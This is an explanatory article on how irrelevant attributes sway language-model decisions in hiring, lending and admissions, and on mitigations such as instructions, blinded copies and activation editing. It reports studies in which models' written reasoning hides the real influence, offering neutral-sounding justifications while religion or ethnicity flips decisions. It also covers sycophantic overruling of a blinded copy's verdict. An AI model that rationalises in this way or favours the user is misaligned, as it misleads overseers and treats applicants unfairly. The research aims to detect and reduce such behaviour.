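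However, a model can personalize its answers usefully without much leakage. On PersistBench questions that require a stored fact, Claude Opus 4.5 failed 2% of the time and Grok 4 failed 5%, but on questions where the stored facts were irrelevant, Claude failed 18% of the time and Grok 86%. Crude filtering removes useful facts along with irrelevant ones. When Pulipaka and colleagues filtered out all facts except those that closely resembled the question, irrelevant influence fell from 50% to 0%, but failures on questions that needed a fact rose from 20% to 97%.

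In *Reading Between the Prompts*, Neplenbroek and colleagues propose that a model should remember what users say about themselves and otherwise stay neutral, even if the conversation fits a stereotype. This is a good default, though it needs an exception for things users clearly imply, such as the age of the child with the homework. Users usually can't see that the model has made a guess, so a wrong one is hard for them to correct. If the guess matters for the answer, the model can ask the user.

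A test of whether a model follows this rule should vary the cue and the stated need separately. Suppose that a user asks what salary to request for a particular job. The earlier conversation is either neutral or about budget travel, and the user either says nothing about money or says that they have savings and can wait for a high offer. These are invented results:

| Earlier conversation | Nothing stated | Can wait for a high offer |
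|---|---|---|
| Neutral | $70,000 | $75,000 |
| Budget travel | $68,500 | $74,400 |

The stated need raises the recommendation by $5,000 after a neutral conversation, which is appropriate. The cue lowers it by $1,500 when the user has said nothing, and still lowers it by $600 when the user has contradicted the guess that they are short of money. A good model would show a clear difference between the columns and none between the rows. Comparing only the rows is not enough, because a model that gives every user the same recommendation would pass.

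A third version of the conversation, in which a friend of the user is taking the budget trip, would help show whether the model is reacting to the topic or to a guess about the user. If a cue carries some information about what people need, the answers may rightly differ a little. To find out how much they should differ, researchers would have to ask real users what they wanted and check whether the adapted answers suited them better than the neutral ones.

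## Whether the model's written reasoning reveals the influence

Many models write out their reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, argue that this text often leaves out things that affected the answer. If they are right, a bank couldn't rely on reading it to find out whether an applicant's religion had played a part.

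Miles Turpin and colleagues gave an early demonstration in 2023. As Barez and colleagues describe it, Turpin's team arranged multiple-choice options in the prompt so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and their accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The models' explanations never mentioned the pattern and defended the wrong option on its merits. *Bias-Augmented Consistency Training Reduces Biased Reasoning in Chain-of-Thought* (2024) reports a manual review of 1,040 pieces of biased reasoning from models of that period, almost none of which mentioned the bias.

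A model writes its reasoning by predicting each token from everything before it. An irrelevant detail in the prompt can therefore change which considerations the reasoning stresses, and those considerations can lead to a different decision. The reasoning then helps cause the decision but doesn't mention the detail that shaped the reasoning. In other cases, the reasoning may not affect the decision at all. Barez and colleagues describe a trigonometry problem that came with the hint "the answer is 4". The model wrote a derivation that ended in 4, but an analysis of its internal processing showed that it had worked backwards from the hint.

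A model may need to write out its steps to solve a hard problem, which makes those steps more informative about what influenced the answer. But a model can decide on a loan or job application without writing any reasoning, so any reasoning it does write is a less reliable guide.

Newer models, trained to reason at length, disclose more in some tests. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, planted hints in 498 questions given to 12 open-weight reasoning models. When a hint changed the answer, the models acknowledged it between 39.7% and 89.9% of the time. These rates are uncertain, because three ways of classifying the same reasoning gave results up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

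The influences in the previous section came from a user's hobbies, conversations and stored facts, which a model has to interpret. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, tested 15 open-weight models with cues of this kind. One scenario concerns a county's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt also contains either a summary of the user's politics or raw material, such as their browser history, from which the model can infer them. The researchers calculated

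undisclosed rate = share of answers that follow the preference × (1 − share of those in which the model says it is adapting)

If half of the answers follow the user's preference and the model discloses this in 40% of those, the rate of undisclosed adaptation is 0.5 × 0.6 = 30%. All 15 models disclosed the adaptation less often when they had to infer the preference than when the prompt stated it. They also disclosed it less often when the cue came from a tool, such as a search of the user's email, than when it was in the user's message.

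But each question had two opposing sides, and only 43% to 58% of the answers took the user's side. Many of those answers might have been the same without the cue, in which case there was no influence for the reasoning to reveal.

### Searching for influences that nobody planted

Arcuschin and colleagues looked for influences that arise in ordinary decisions. They call a concept an unverbalized bias if it meets two conditions. It must shift the model's decisions systematically in one direction, and the model must cite it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision flips. Their search is automatic and needs only the model's outputs:

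1. A language model reads 30 of the applications and proposes concepts that might affect a decision, such as gender or tone. It does not see the tested model's answers.
2. Another model writes two versions of each application, one with the concept and one without it or with its opposite. A third model judges whether the versions differ in other ways that could matter, and the researchers drop the concept if too many of them do.
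3. The tested model decides on a sample of the original applications. If it cites the concept in more than 30% of its responses, the concept drops out.
4. The tested model decides on both versions, starting with about 200 pairs. If it cites the concept in more than 30% of the flipped cases, the concept drops out here too.
5. A statistical test checks whether the flips favour one version. If the result is still unclear, the search continues with more pairs.

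The test is McNemar's, as in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues. It uses only the flipped pairs and calculates how often chance alone would split them at least as unevenly between the two versions.

Testing many concepts would produce false alarms, so Arcuschin and colleagues use the Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual 5% threshold by the number of concepts. With 100 concepts, the threshold becomes 0.05 / 100 = 0.0005, and the probability of even one false alarm is at most 5%. They apply the correction separately to each of the 21 combinations of model and task, so about one false alarm could remain among the 52 biases they report.

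Looking at the results after every stage also gives chance more opportunities, so the threshold is much stricter early on. When a share t of the applications has gone through the test, the threshold is

α(t) = 2 × [1 − Φ(z / √t)]

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution and z is the value that gives the corrected threshold when t = 1. For a threshold of 0.0005, z is about 3.48. Halfway through, z / √0.5 is about 4.92, and the result must be so extreme that chance would produce it less than once in a million tests. The search also abandons a concept if a simulation gives it less than a 1% chance of ever reaching significance. Stopping early saved about a third of the cost, which came to roughly $5,000 in total.

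### A sentence about religion

In their main example, Claude Sonnet 4 decided on two loan applications that were identical except for a sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation. Claude rejected one, saying the applicant's debt-to-income ratio was an insurmountable problem, and approved the other, saying the applicant's creditworthiness outweighed the same ratio. It cited religion in neither decision. Karvonen and Marks had found similarly neutral-sounding justifications in hiring.

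Over 2,500 applications, Claude approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often than those from the majority religion, a net difference of about 92 approvals. A split of 221 flips to 129, for example, would fit the published figures:

χ² = (|221 − 129| − 1)² / (221 + 129) = 91² / 350 ≈ 23.7

Chance would produce a value this high about once in a million tests. (Arcuschin and colleagues also mark this test as one that stopped early, so the actual number of applications, and with it the net difference, may have been smaller.)

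Claude cited religion in 12.4% of the 350 flipped cases, or about 43. Some of the other decisions would have flipped anyway, so Claude didn't necessarily conceal the influence of religion in all of them. The models ran at a temperature of 0.7 and answered each version once, so a borderline application could get a "yes" one time and a "no" the next. Suppose that 258 of the flips were noise, 129 in each direction, and religion caused the other 92. If all 43 citations were among those 92, Claude cited religion in almost half of the cases where it mattered. This is the most generous reading, but the published numbers don't rule it out.

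The same excuse fails for another of Claude's biases. In one pair of loan applications, a 55-year-old janitor reports an income of $156,564. When the application described him as Caucasian, Claude found the income implausible for a janitor and suspected fraud. When it described him as African American, Claude called the income strong and approved the loan. Across 1,490 applications, the approval rate was 6.0 percentage points higher for minority applicants, or about 89 more approvals. The reported statistical significance implies that about 150 decisions changed with the applicant's ethnicity, and Claude cited ethnicity in 1.7% of them, or two or three. Even if all of those were among the 89 additional approvals, Claude disclosed the influence only about 3% of the time.

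Running the same application several times would show how many of the flipped decisions are noise. This matters for newer models too. In the hiring tests in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?* (2026), rerunning GPT-6.1 Sol changed its shortlists more than changing the demographic cues in CVs did.

Reasoning may even add to the instability. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) had three models predict people's incomes, reoffending or credit defaults, with and without written reasoning, using 41,404 pairs of profiles that differed only in race or sex. Reasoning removed 620 flips, where the two profiles in a pair received different predictions, but created 3,508 new ones. The gaps between groups changed by at most 3.5 points, in no consistent direction, so most of the new flips must have cancelled out.

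Pan and colleagues conclude that sampling can't explain the increase because they used temperature 0. But a long chain of reasoning could magnify any small change in the prompt, including a meaningless one. Changing an application number instead of the person's sex would show how much of the effect is due to sex.

### What seven models left out

Arcuschin and colleagues tested seven models from 2025 on hiring, loans and university admissions. The table shows whom each model favoured without usually citing the reason, and by how many percentage points. A range means that several versions of the same concept were significant.

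| Model | Hiring | Loans | Admissions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | Black candidates 3.3 | women 2.1, good English 3.5, formal tone 3.3 | minorities 4.9–5.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | women 5.0 | good English 4.8, formal tone 4.4 | minorities 4.7–5.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | women 2.9 | women 2.7–2.8, good English 2.1 | women 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | women 2.8–3.0, Black candidates 2.8–3.4 | women 1.5–1.7 | women 2.6–2.7, minorities 2.6–2.9 |
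| Grok 4.1 Fast | Black candidates 2.7–3.1 | women 2.1 | none |
| QwQ-32B | women 3.1–3.7, Black candidates 3.5–5.1, Spanish speakers 4.0 | women 2.2, minorities 2.0–2.2 | women 6.0 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | women 2.8–5.1, Black candidates 3.0–3.7 | ethnic minorities 3.7–6.0, minority religions 3.7 | minorities 4.6 |

All the effects of gender favour women, and all the effects of race, ethnicity and religion favour minorities. This agrees with most hiring audits of models from the same period. Like Törnberg, Arcuschin and colleagues suspect an overcorrection in training, but they say they have no direct evidence for it.

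About a third of the 52 biases have a 95% confidence interval that includes zero, which seems to contradict their statistical significance. This is probably because the intervals come from a method for two independent samples, which ignores the pairing and makes the intervals too wide. McNemar's test is therefore more reliable here.

### Spanish, good English and a formal tone

The preferences for Spanish, good English and a formal tone are the hardest results to judge. They are also the most surprising, because earlier audits had not looked for them.

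QwQ favoured Spanish speakers for an IT job at Meta that did not require Spanish. To test whether this was due to the language skill or an association with Hispanic people, Arcuschin and colleagues compared four languages in four other models. Spanish raised the acceptance rate by 3.5 to 5.0 points, while French changed it by −0.5 to 2.0 and German by −2.5 to 1.0. Mandarin had a clear effect in only one model. The researchers think this pattern suggests an ethnic or cultural component. But Spanish is also much more useful to an American employer than French or German, which would produce the same pattern. None of these results remained statistically significant after correction.

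For loans, the models received the same finances described in flawless English or with frequent grammatical errors. Once a lender knows someone's income, debts and credit score, their grammar probably adds little to a prediction of whether they will repay. It might still be weak evidence of carelessness or fraud, so the correct effect is not necessarily zero, and calculating it would require data on loan repayment. But grammar can also indicate that someone grew up speaking another language. A lender that thinks national origin should not affect its decisions has a reason to ignore grammar even if it predicts repayment slightly.

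Judging loan applicants by their tone is less of an ethical problem, but it is no better supported by evidence. Gemma 3 27B rejected a man with an income of $197,930 who wanted a loan to "take a nice vacation", and called the purpose a red flag. It approved him when he wrote more formally. People who write casually might default more often, but the study doesn't show that they do.

### Where the search can go wrong

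The example about tone also changes more than the tone. In the formal version, the applicant wants his family to recharge and create lasting memories, while the excerpt from the casual version mentions only himself. A family holiday may have seemed a better reason to borrow. The Spanish versions have a similar flaw, since some add experience in translating documents.

Arcuschin and colleagues removed 235 of 556 concepts for this reason. Their judging model rated up to 100 pairs per concept, and a concept passed if at least 75% of those pairs differed in little besides the concept. Résumé length failed, for example, because the shorter résumés also lost achievements. But a concept could pass with a quarter of its pairs flawed, and flawed pairs could account for much of an effect of 3 or 4 points.

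The 30% limit on the citation rate seems to matter less. Of the 1,185 concepts with flipped decisions, a quarter had a citation rate of at most 10%, and more than half had one above 50%. Only 8.2% fell between 20% and 40%, where a slightly different limit would change the outcome. The researchers also applied several limits to the hiring results, but this check is less useful because it appears to count every concept that entered the test as significant. It lists 82 concepts for Gemma 3 12B, while the main results contain only one.

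Another model decides whether the reasoning cites a concept, and it agreed with two human readers on 84 of 100 samples. Most of its errors were false mentions, where it said the reasoning cited a concept that it didn't. These errors make the search miss real biases rather than report false ones. When the researchers told Gemma 3 27B to follow a secret bias, the search found 34 of 40, and a false mention caused each of the six misses. This test was fairly easy, because the instruction was to always approve one group and always reject the other. With the usual sample sizes, the search can reliably detect only effects of about 4 to 5 points or more, so it must miss many smaller ones.

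The search also can't find a bias that the proposing model doesn't suggest. That model receives only 30 applications per task and may miss the kind of odd association that makes leakage surprising. Five repetitions of the whole search for one model and task found a gender bias every time, biases related to English proficiency and formal tone four times, and a bias related to minority ethnicity only twice. No repetition reversed the direction of an earlier result.

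### Influences that models do mention

Most concepts missing from the results were excluded because the model mentioned them too often. In hiring, the search considered 90 concepts for Claude Sonnet 4. Claude cited 19 of them too often in its original decisions to count as unverbalized, and another 46 too often when its decision flipped. Of the remaining 25, 19 had no significant effect and 6 were unverbalized biases. The check for mentions came before the final statistical test, so the 65 excluded concepts did not necessarily influence Claude's decisions.

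Some disclosed influences were much larger than the undisclosed ones. Living near the job raised the acceptance rate by 20.0 points, and a willingness to learn raised it by 18.0. The model's reasoning mentioned each factor in every case where it flipped the decision. A recruiter could defend both reasons. Good English raised acceptance by 21.5 points in hiring, where the model cited it in 79% of cases, but the models that rewarded it in loan decisions rarely mentioned it.

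How often models disclose an influence also depends on the attribute. *How to train your model organism* (2026) describes models that researchers deliberately trained to hold a bias. When these models gave the biased answer, their reasoning used the person's race in 79% of cases, gender in 44% and age in only 9%. The three biases involved different questions, so the attribute may not be the only cause of the difference. In an older test with questions about stereotypes, *Walk the Talk?* (2025) finds that explanations consistently left out people's identities, whether or not these had affected the answer. Searching the reasoning for prejudiced statements would not reliably reveal bias, because models often give gender-biased answers without making any such statement, according to *Mechanics of Bias and Reasoning* (2026).

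Differences between models can be just as large. In admissions, Grok 4.1 Fast discussed whether an applicant belonged to a minority in 67.5% of its original responses, compared with 6.0% for GPT-4.1 and 1.0% for Claude Sonnet 4. Grok wrote that a student named Shanice was probably from an underrepresented minority and would add diversity. Its admissions entry in the table is blank largely because it mentioned 69 of the 79 concepts too often for them to be tested, so the blank is not evidence that its decisions were unbiased.

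A model can also mention a factor without admitting that it influenced the answer. In loan decisions, Grok sometimes noted an applicant's background and called it irrelevant. Arcuschin and colleagues count such a dismissal as a mention, so a model that denied an influence in every response would pass their check even if the influence were real.

Training a model to reason does not seem to make it more likely to mention such influences. QwQ-32B and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct come from the same base model, but only QwQ was trained to reason at length. On the loan task, the check for mentions removed 97% of the significant concepts in both models, leaving each with three unverbalized biases. Only QwQ favoured women, while Qwen2.5 favoured a formal tone.

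## Ignoring, hiding or editing out an attribute when the model is used

A model's written reasoning often omits an attribute that changed its decision, so checking the reasoning is not a dependable safeguard. It would be better to prevent the attribute from influencing the decision, which does not necessarily require retraining. A user can remove the attribute from the input or tell the model to ignore it, and someone with access to the model's internals can edit the activations that represent it.

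### Telling a model to ignore race and gender

Christian and Mazor's 65 yes-or-no scenarios allow a strict test of instructions because each scenario has eight versions that state race and gender and a blinded version that omits them. The scenarios come from a dataset that Tamkin and colleagues published in 2023. A language model wrote that dataset, and the wording often differed in other ways when the person's demographics changed. For example, a 60-year-old woman applying to join the military was "elderly" if she was white and "young" if she was Hispanic. Christian and Mazor therefore wrote one template per scenario and filled in only the race, the gender and the matching grammar.

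Researchers tried three instructions on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and GPT-4.1. One told the model not to discriminate, another told it to ignore all information about race and gender, and the third asked what it would have decided without that information.

They then measured two things. The average gap between groups shows whether a model says "yes" more readily to some people than to others across all the scenarios. The distance from the blinded answer shows how far the model is from what it would have said without the information:

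distance = average of |log-odds of "yes" with race and gender − log-odds of "yes" without them|

The instructions reduced most of the gaps. Both models still favoured Black people under all three instructions, though, and Qwen's preference for women grew slightly under two of them. The distance increased every time:

| Instruction | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-4.1 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1.34 | 3.85 |
| do not discriminate | 2.48 | 4.85 |
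| ignore race and gender | 2.49 | 4.64 |
| what if you had not known? | 5.46 | 9.24 |

An invented example shows how the gap can shrink while the distance grows. A model decides on a loan and a promotion, and the numbers are the log-odds of "yes":

| | Blinded | Woman, no instruction | Man, no instruction | Woman, told to ignore gender | Man, told to ignore gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loan | 1 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 4 | 2 |
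| Promotion | −1 | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1 | 3 |

Without the instruction, women average 0.5 and men −0.5, so the gap is 1. Every answer is 0.5 away from the blinded one, so the average distance is 0.5. With the instruction, women and men both average 2.5, so the gap is zero. But the four answers are now 3, 1, 2 and 4 away from the blinded ones, so the average distance is 2.5.

In this example, the model has become more willing to say "yes" to everyone, and now grants a promotion that it would have refused if it had been blinded to gender. It also treats women and men more differently than before within each decision, but the differences favor women in some decisions and men in others, so they cancel out in the average.

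Christian and Mazor found that Qwen became more positive overall under every instruction, and that GPT-4.1 did so when told to ignore race and gender. Prompts could also reverse a bias: in a scholarship scenario, GPT-4.1 at first favoured men by 0.67, but it favoured women by 1.95 when asked what it would have decided without knowing the applicant's race and gender. In the same scenario, Qwen went from favouring women by 0.22 to favouring men by 1.19 when told not to discriminate.

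A general shift toward "yes" is less serious than a reversal, because a bank that notices the shift can set a stricter threshold for everyone. The distance doesn't distinguish between the two. Reporting how much the eight versions of each scenario differ from one another would help, since a general shift doesn't affect that number.

Some of the distance may also come from the instruction itself. The blinded baseline seems to use the plain yes-or-no question throughout, so a model that answers hypothetical questions more favorably would move away from the baseline even if race and gender had no effect on its answers. Adding the same instruction to the blinded scenarios would show the size of this effect. This effect probably can't explain the reversals in the scholarship scenario, where the instruction is the same for men and women.

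Christian and Mazor compare the failure to hindsight bias, people's inability to reconstruct what they would have thought before they learned something. A model that has been given the applicant's race can't simply remove its influence. It can only estimate how the information affected its answer and adjust to compensate, and the correction may be too large or in the wrong direction.

Giving the model a redacted text did not solve this. In a fourth test, the conversation contained the full scenario followed by a correctly redacted version, and the user asked the model to consider only the redacted one. Race and gender no longer had a significant average effect, but the distance was 3.81 for Qwen and 7.25 for GPT-4.1, well above the level without any instruction. GPT-4.1 was too positive and Qwen too negative.

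Studies of hiring also give little reason to rely on instructions. *Quantifying Gender Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that neither of two prompts meant to reduce gender bias does so consistently. Both worked best on pay, where the bias favoured men. Karvonen and Marks found hiring gaps when they included realistic company details, and warnings against discrimination did not prevent them. The gaps favoured historically disadvantaged groups, which one of the warnings explicitly prohibited.

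### Telling a model not to mention something

An instruction to ignore race has to mention race, which may itself keep the concept active. In a well-known 1987 psychology experiment, people told not to think of a white bear found it hard to avoid thinking of one. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati looked for a similar effect in a Llama model with 8 billion parameters.

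They used 17 concepts, such as knives, passwords and white bears, and 136 requests such as "Describe an arctic environment." Each request came in five versions. They then measured how close in meaning the model's text was to the concept:

| Addition to the request | Similarity to the concept | Texts that name the concept |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.275 | 10.0% |
| include the concept | 0.395 | 48.3% |
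| do not mention the concept | 0.284 | 0% |
| do not mention something that fits a description of the concept | 0.282 | 0% |
| do not mention an unrelated concept | 0.299 | 12.3% |

When a prompt told models not to mention a concept, their texts were closer to that concept than when the prompt didn't bring it up. For example, models told not to mention self-harm often wrote about crisis management and psychiatric care instead. The average effect is small, about a tenth of the effect of asking for the concept directly.

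The last row of the table makes this hard to interpret. Text from a model told to avoid white bears was less similar to white bears than text from a model told to avoid flowers, which is what a user would want. Perhaps any prohibition makes a description more conventional, and a conventional description of the Arctic is closer to white bears.

This comparison isn't entirely fair either. Ramnauth and Scassellati removed texts that named the forbidden concept from the results for prohibitions, but apparently not from the others, which raises the other averages. The removal also puts the 0% in doubt, because the row for direct prohibitions is based on 375 texts and the row without a prohibition on 408. If all 33 missing texts named the concept, the model broke the rule about 8% of the time, almost as often as it named the concept without a rule. Removing such texts from every row would give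 a clearer answer.

The study also used probes to detect the concept in the model's activations. At one early layer, the average probe score was 0.07 when the request did not mention the concept, 0.88 when it prohibited the concept and 0.87 when it asked for it. The two high scores are unsurprising, since a model has to process a word to follow an instruction about it. Across the whole model, prohibiting the concept did not make it easier to detect than asking for it, so the study found no general rebound like the one the psychology experiment suggests. *Don't Think of the White Bear* (Mann, Saxena and Tandon, 2025) does report a rebound immediately after such instructions. The rebound was stronger when the instruction was followed by a longer text or one on a related subject, while repetition helped the model suppress the concept.

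These experiments show why a model's silence about an attribute is poor evidence that the attribute had no influence. Because they concern what a model writes, they don't establish that the words "ignore race" make a loan decision more biased.

### Asking a blinded copy

The surest way to keep a model from using an attribute is to remove it before the model reads the input. An employer can easily remove a name that has its own field in a form. Removing an attribute is harder in a conversation, where the user may reveal it before anyone knows that a decision will follow.

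Christian and Mazor use an ability that people lack, which is to consult a copy of oneself that has not heard the information. They gave both models a tool that sends a prompt to a fresh copy of the same model and returns its answer. The process has four steps:

1. The model reads the full scenario, including race and gender.
2. It writes a new version without them and sends this to the copy.
3. The copy, which has no access to the earlier conversation, answers "yes" or "no".
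4. The original model reads this answer and gives its own.

Without an instruction about bias, Qwen used the tool 0% of the time and GPT-4.1 3% of the time. When told to ignore race and gender, Qwen used it 30% of the time and GPT-4.1 24%. Asking the models what they would have decided without the information raised the rate to 35% for GPT-4.1 but only 8% for Qwen. An instruction not to discriminate had almost no effect, perhaps because it doesn't suggest that the model should do without the information.

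The models also made mistakes when removing the information. GPT-4.1 never stated the person's race or gender to the copy, but it left in "he" or "she" in 33% of its messages when told to ignore them, and in 18% when asked what it would have decided. Qwen left in gendered pronouns in 78% and 65% of its messages, respectively, and occasionally stated the race outright. Some messages left out the question, as if the copy could see the earlier conversation.

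To find out what happens when the redaction is correct, Christian and Mazor wrote the blinded message themselves and showed the model each possible reply from the copy. They combined the results as follows:

P(yes) = P(copy says yes) × P(yes after the copy's yes) + P(copy says no) × P(yes after the copy's no)

Suppose the copy answers "yes" 60% of the time, and the original model answers "yes" 90% of the time after receiving a "yes" from the copy and 20% of the time after receiving a "no". The final probability of "yes" is 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 62%.

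With correct redaction, both models mostly accepted the copy's answer. They no longer significantly favoured any group, and under all three instructions the distance was smaller than it had been without any instruction. This was the only method in the study that improved both measures.

The distance did not fall to zero, but that doesn't necessarily mean race still mattered. If the copy gives "yes" a probability of 99.99% and the original model departs from the copy's answer at random 1% of the time, the final probability of "yes" is about 99%. The log-odds then drop from 9.2 to 4.6, although the decision hardly ever changes.

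### When the model overrules its copy

The clearest results on disagreement come from a second test, in which the attribute was the user's role. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes, such as roommates disagreeing about washing up, and gave both sides of each story. The user claimed one side and asked which side the model supported. The models tended to favour the user, a form of sycophancy (saying what the user wants to hear). Switching the user's side while keeping the text the same moved the log-odds by 16.10 in Qwen and 9.34 in GPT-4.1.

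Instructions had uneven effects here too. They left Qwen with a shift of more than 11. When told not to be sycophantic, GPT-4.1 overcorrected by siding against the user, with a shift of −5.94.

For the blinded copy, "me" and "them" became people with random letters for names. Qwen accepted the copy's verdict in 85% of cases and GPT-4.1 in 79%. Acceptance depended on whom the verdict favoured:

| | Verdict favours the user | Verdict goes against the user |
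|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 94% | 89% |
| GPT-4.1 | 83% | 76% |

(Qwen's overall rate of 85% can't be an average of 94% and 89%, so these figures probably cover different sets of instructions.)

Bias toward the user was much smaller than with instructions alone, but it remained significant. Christian and Mazor conclude that the models were sometimes "knowingly sycophantic", because they saw an unbiased answer and overruled it in the user's favour. "Knowingly" is a strong word, since a model may simply give the blinded copy's answer limited weight and combine it with an unchanged preference for the user. The result shows that the user's identity can still affect the final answer after the model has seen the blinded one.

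A disagreement between the model and its copy is also easier to check than a chain of thought. The message to the copy and the copy's reply are recorded, so an auditor can see whether the message contained the attribute and whether the model followed the reply. The auditor could also look for a pattern in the cases where the model overrode the reply. The model's stated reason for an override may still be a rationalisation.

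If a company has a correct redacted version and a blinded answer, it could use that answer itself, so the original model can't override it. Letting the original model decide makes more sense when the redaction may have removed something important. A medical decision may depend on the patient's sex, for example, and Christian and Mazor acknowledge that knowing such facts can sometimes make a decision fairer. They also suggest removing the information from the conversation history, so the model continues as its own blinded copy. Consulting a copy and writing out a chain of thought both take more time and computing power.

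### What a redacted text still contains

A blinded copy has no information about the applicant's race or gender beyond what is in the text, but the text may still contain proxies. In *Small Changes, Big Impact*, Tan, Khoo and colleagues (2026) tested how much of this information remains in résumés without names. They wrote résumés for 100 jobs in Singapore and added languages, activities, volunteering and hobbies typical of eight groups, such as Malay women or Chinese men. This produced 4,000 versions with the same qualifications.

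All the models tested could identify the groups. Their F1 scores, which combine how many members of a group a model finds with how often its guesses are right, were 0.93 to 1.00 for ethnicity and 0.91 to 0.98 for gender, where 1 is perfect. Languages alone were enough to reveal ethnicity to Gemini 3 Flash, which scored at least 0.97 with them as the only clue and 0.13 with no clues. Gender depended on several weaker clues. The score rose from 0.47 with languages alone to 0.77 when activities were added, 0.86 when volunteering was added and 0.98 when hobbies were added. The test always removed languages last, so it doesn't show whether hiding only them would conceal ethnicity. Volunteering at a mosque, for example, might still reveal it.

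Across the 18 models in the study, résumés typical of Chinese and Caucasian men generally did best, and those typical of Malay and Indian women were usually near the bottom. Asking the models to explain briefly before deciding did not reliably help.

As with instructions, the result depends on the measure. In one test, each model scored the 40 versions for a job, plus one without the personal section, from 1 to 100. If the added details are irrelevant, all 41 should tie for the top score. Averaged over the models, the best and worst groups differed by only 6.3 percentage points in how often they got the top score, but the average group got it for only about 30% of the jobs. The models treated the groups fairly similarly, but supposedly irrelevant details still affected which versions scored highest.

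A tie among 41 résumés is a very strict standard, since a difference of one point breaks it. Some of the details may be relevant. A robotics club suggests technical interest, and a second language can be useful in Singapore even if the advertisement does not ask for it. Tan and colleagues deliberately chose stereotypical details, so ordinary résumés probably reveal less. However, the groups ranked similarly across male-dominated, female-dominated and neutral occupations, which is their best evidence that the details were not simply useful.

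Even word choice can be a proxy for a removed attribute. *Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examines German résumés that language models wrote. After anonymisation and the removal of gendered wording, simple statistics on word use still predicted gender well, but ethnicity only weakly. In a Qwen model's résumés, one of the words that helped predict gender was "ergebnisorientiert" (goal-oriented). Deleting every such word would be impractical and would make the résumés less informative.

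### Moving activations to the midpoint

One can try to remove what the model infers from the clues instead of searching the text for every clue. Karvonen and Marks do this with affine concept editing, which changes the model's activations while it runs. CoDA, the method for amplifying a neglected word in a factual question, also works while the model runs, but it changes the model's final scores.

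The method first needs texts that clearly signal two groups, such as Black and White candidates. Karvonen and Marks took theirs from the same synthetic dataset by Tamkin and colleagues, not from the résumés on which they later tested the method. At each layer, they average the activations for each group, which gives two points, r₊ and r₋. The difference between the points, divided by how much each activation normally varies and scaled to length 1, gives a direction u. The position of an activation vector v along this direction is the dot product ⟨v, u⟩, and the midpoint between the groups is

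b = (⟨r₊, u⟩ + ⟨r₋, u⟩) / 2

During use, the program moves every activation vector to this midpoint:

v′ = v − (⟨v, u⟩ − b) u

It does this for every token at every layer, with one direction for race and another for gender.

A real activation vector has thousands of numbers, but this example uses two. Suppose the group averages are (4, 6) and (1, 2), and both numbers vary equally, so scaling makes no difference. The averages differ by (3, 4), which has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). The averages lie at 0.6 × 4 + 0.8 × 6 = 7.2 and 0.6 × 1 + 0.8 × 2 = 2.2 along this direction, and the midpoint is 4.7.

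Now take two equally qualified candidates with the activations (5, 5) and (2, 1). Their positions along u are 7 and 2. The first has to move back by 2.3 and the second forward by 2.7:

(5, 5) − 2.3 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.62, 3.16)

(2, 1) + 2.7 × (0.6, 0.8) = (3.62, 3.16)

Both end up at the same point, so the rest of the model cannot distinguish them. A difference at right angles to u, which might represent experience or education, would remain.

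A simpler method, zero-ablation, sets the position along u to 0 instead of the midpoint. In the example, both candidates would end up at (0.8, −0.6), far from either group average. Later layers may not be able to process such unusual values. Karvonen and Marks found that zero-ablation worked for two of their models but impaired the Gemma 3 models so severely that they stopped giving valid answers.

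### Smaller gaps, at some cost

Affine concept editing reduced the hiring gaps in all four open-weight models to less than 2.5 percentage points, and typically to less than 1. It also reduced the preference for candidates from historically Black colleges. Its main advantage over deleting names is that it can also affect what the model infers from a proxy, such as a candidate's college.

The cost in general ability was small for most of the models. MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, gave these results:

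| Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.92% | 79.82% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 75.67% | 75.19% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 77.29% | 76.18% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 73.19% | 69.48% |

A multiple-choice test may miss changes in the decisions themselves. In the simple hiring test, the average acceptance rate changed by at most 1.8 percentage points. In the realistic test, it rose from 53.5% to 67.0% for Gemma 3 12B and fell from 39.7% to 32.9% for Mistral. Karvonen and Marks attribute these changes mainly to correcting bias.

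That seems unlikely for Gemma. Moving two equally large groups to their average rate doesn't change the overall rate. Even if the edit raised everyone to the rate of the most favoured group, the overall rate would rise by only about half the racial gap plus half the gender gap. If both gaps were 12 points, the largest average gap in the study, the rise would be about 12 points, less than the actual 13.5. The edit therefore probably made Gemma more lenient in general, much as the instructions made Qwen more positive.

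The study measures gaps between groups, so a small remaining gap doesn't show that the edited model decides as it would have without the information. One could test this by comparing the edited model's answers on résumés with names to the original model's answers on the same résumés without names.

Editing requires access to the model's activations, which a company has for a model with open weights but usually not for one it rents. The company also has to name the attribute and have examples of it. Karvonen and Marks covered only race, with Black and White candidates, and gender, with men and women. A company that has not noticed that its model favours Spanish speakers will not build a direction for Spanish, and an association such as koalas and eucalyptus would need its own direction. Consistency training, which teaches a model to answer both versions of a prompt alike, needs no direction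 but changes the model permanently.

### What a single direction misses

Moving activations along one direction removes only differences that lie along it. Suppose that along another direction, one group's activations are all near 0, while half of the other group's are near 3 and half near −3. Both groups average 0, so the difference between their averages gives no direction to edit. But a classifier that uses the distance from 0 could tell the groups apart perfectly.

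Simai, Ravfogel and Shaham (2026), in *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering*, try to remove such patterns as well. They train a small network, separate from the language model, to turn each activation vector into a code. A second network has to rebuild the original vector from the code and the attribute together. The training minimises

loss = reconstruction error + λ × dependence between the code and the attribute

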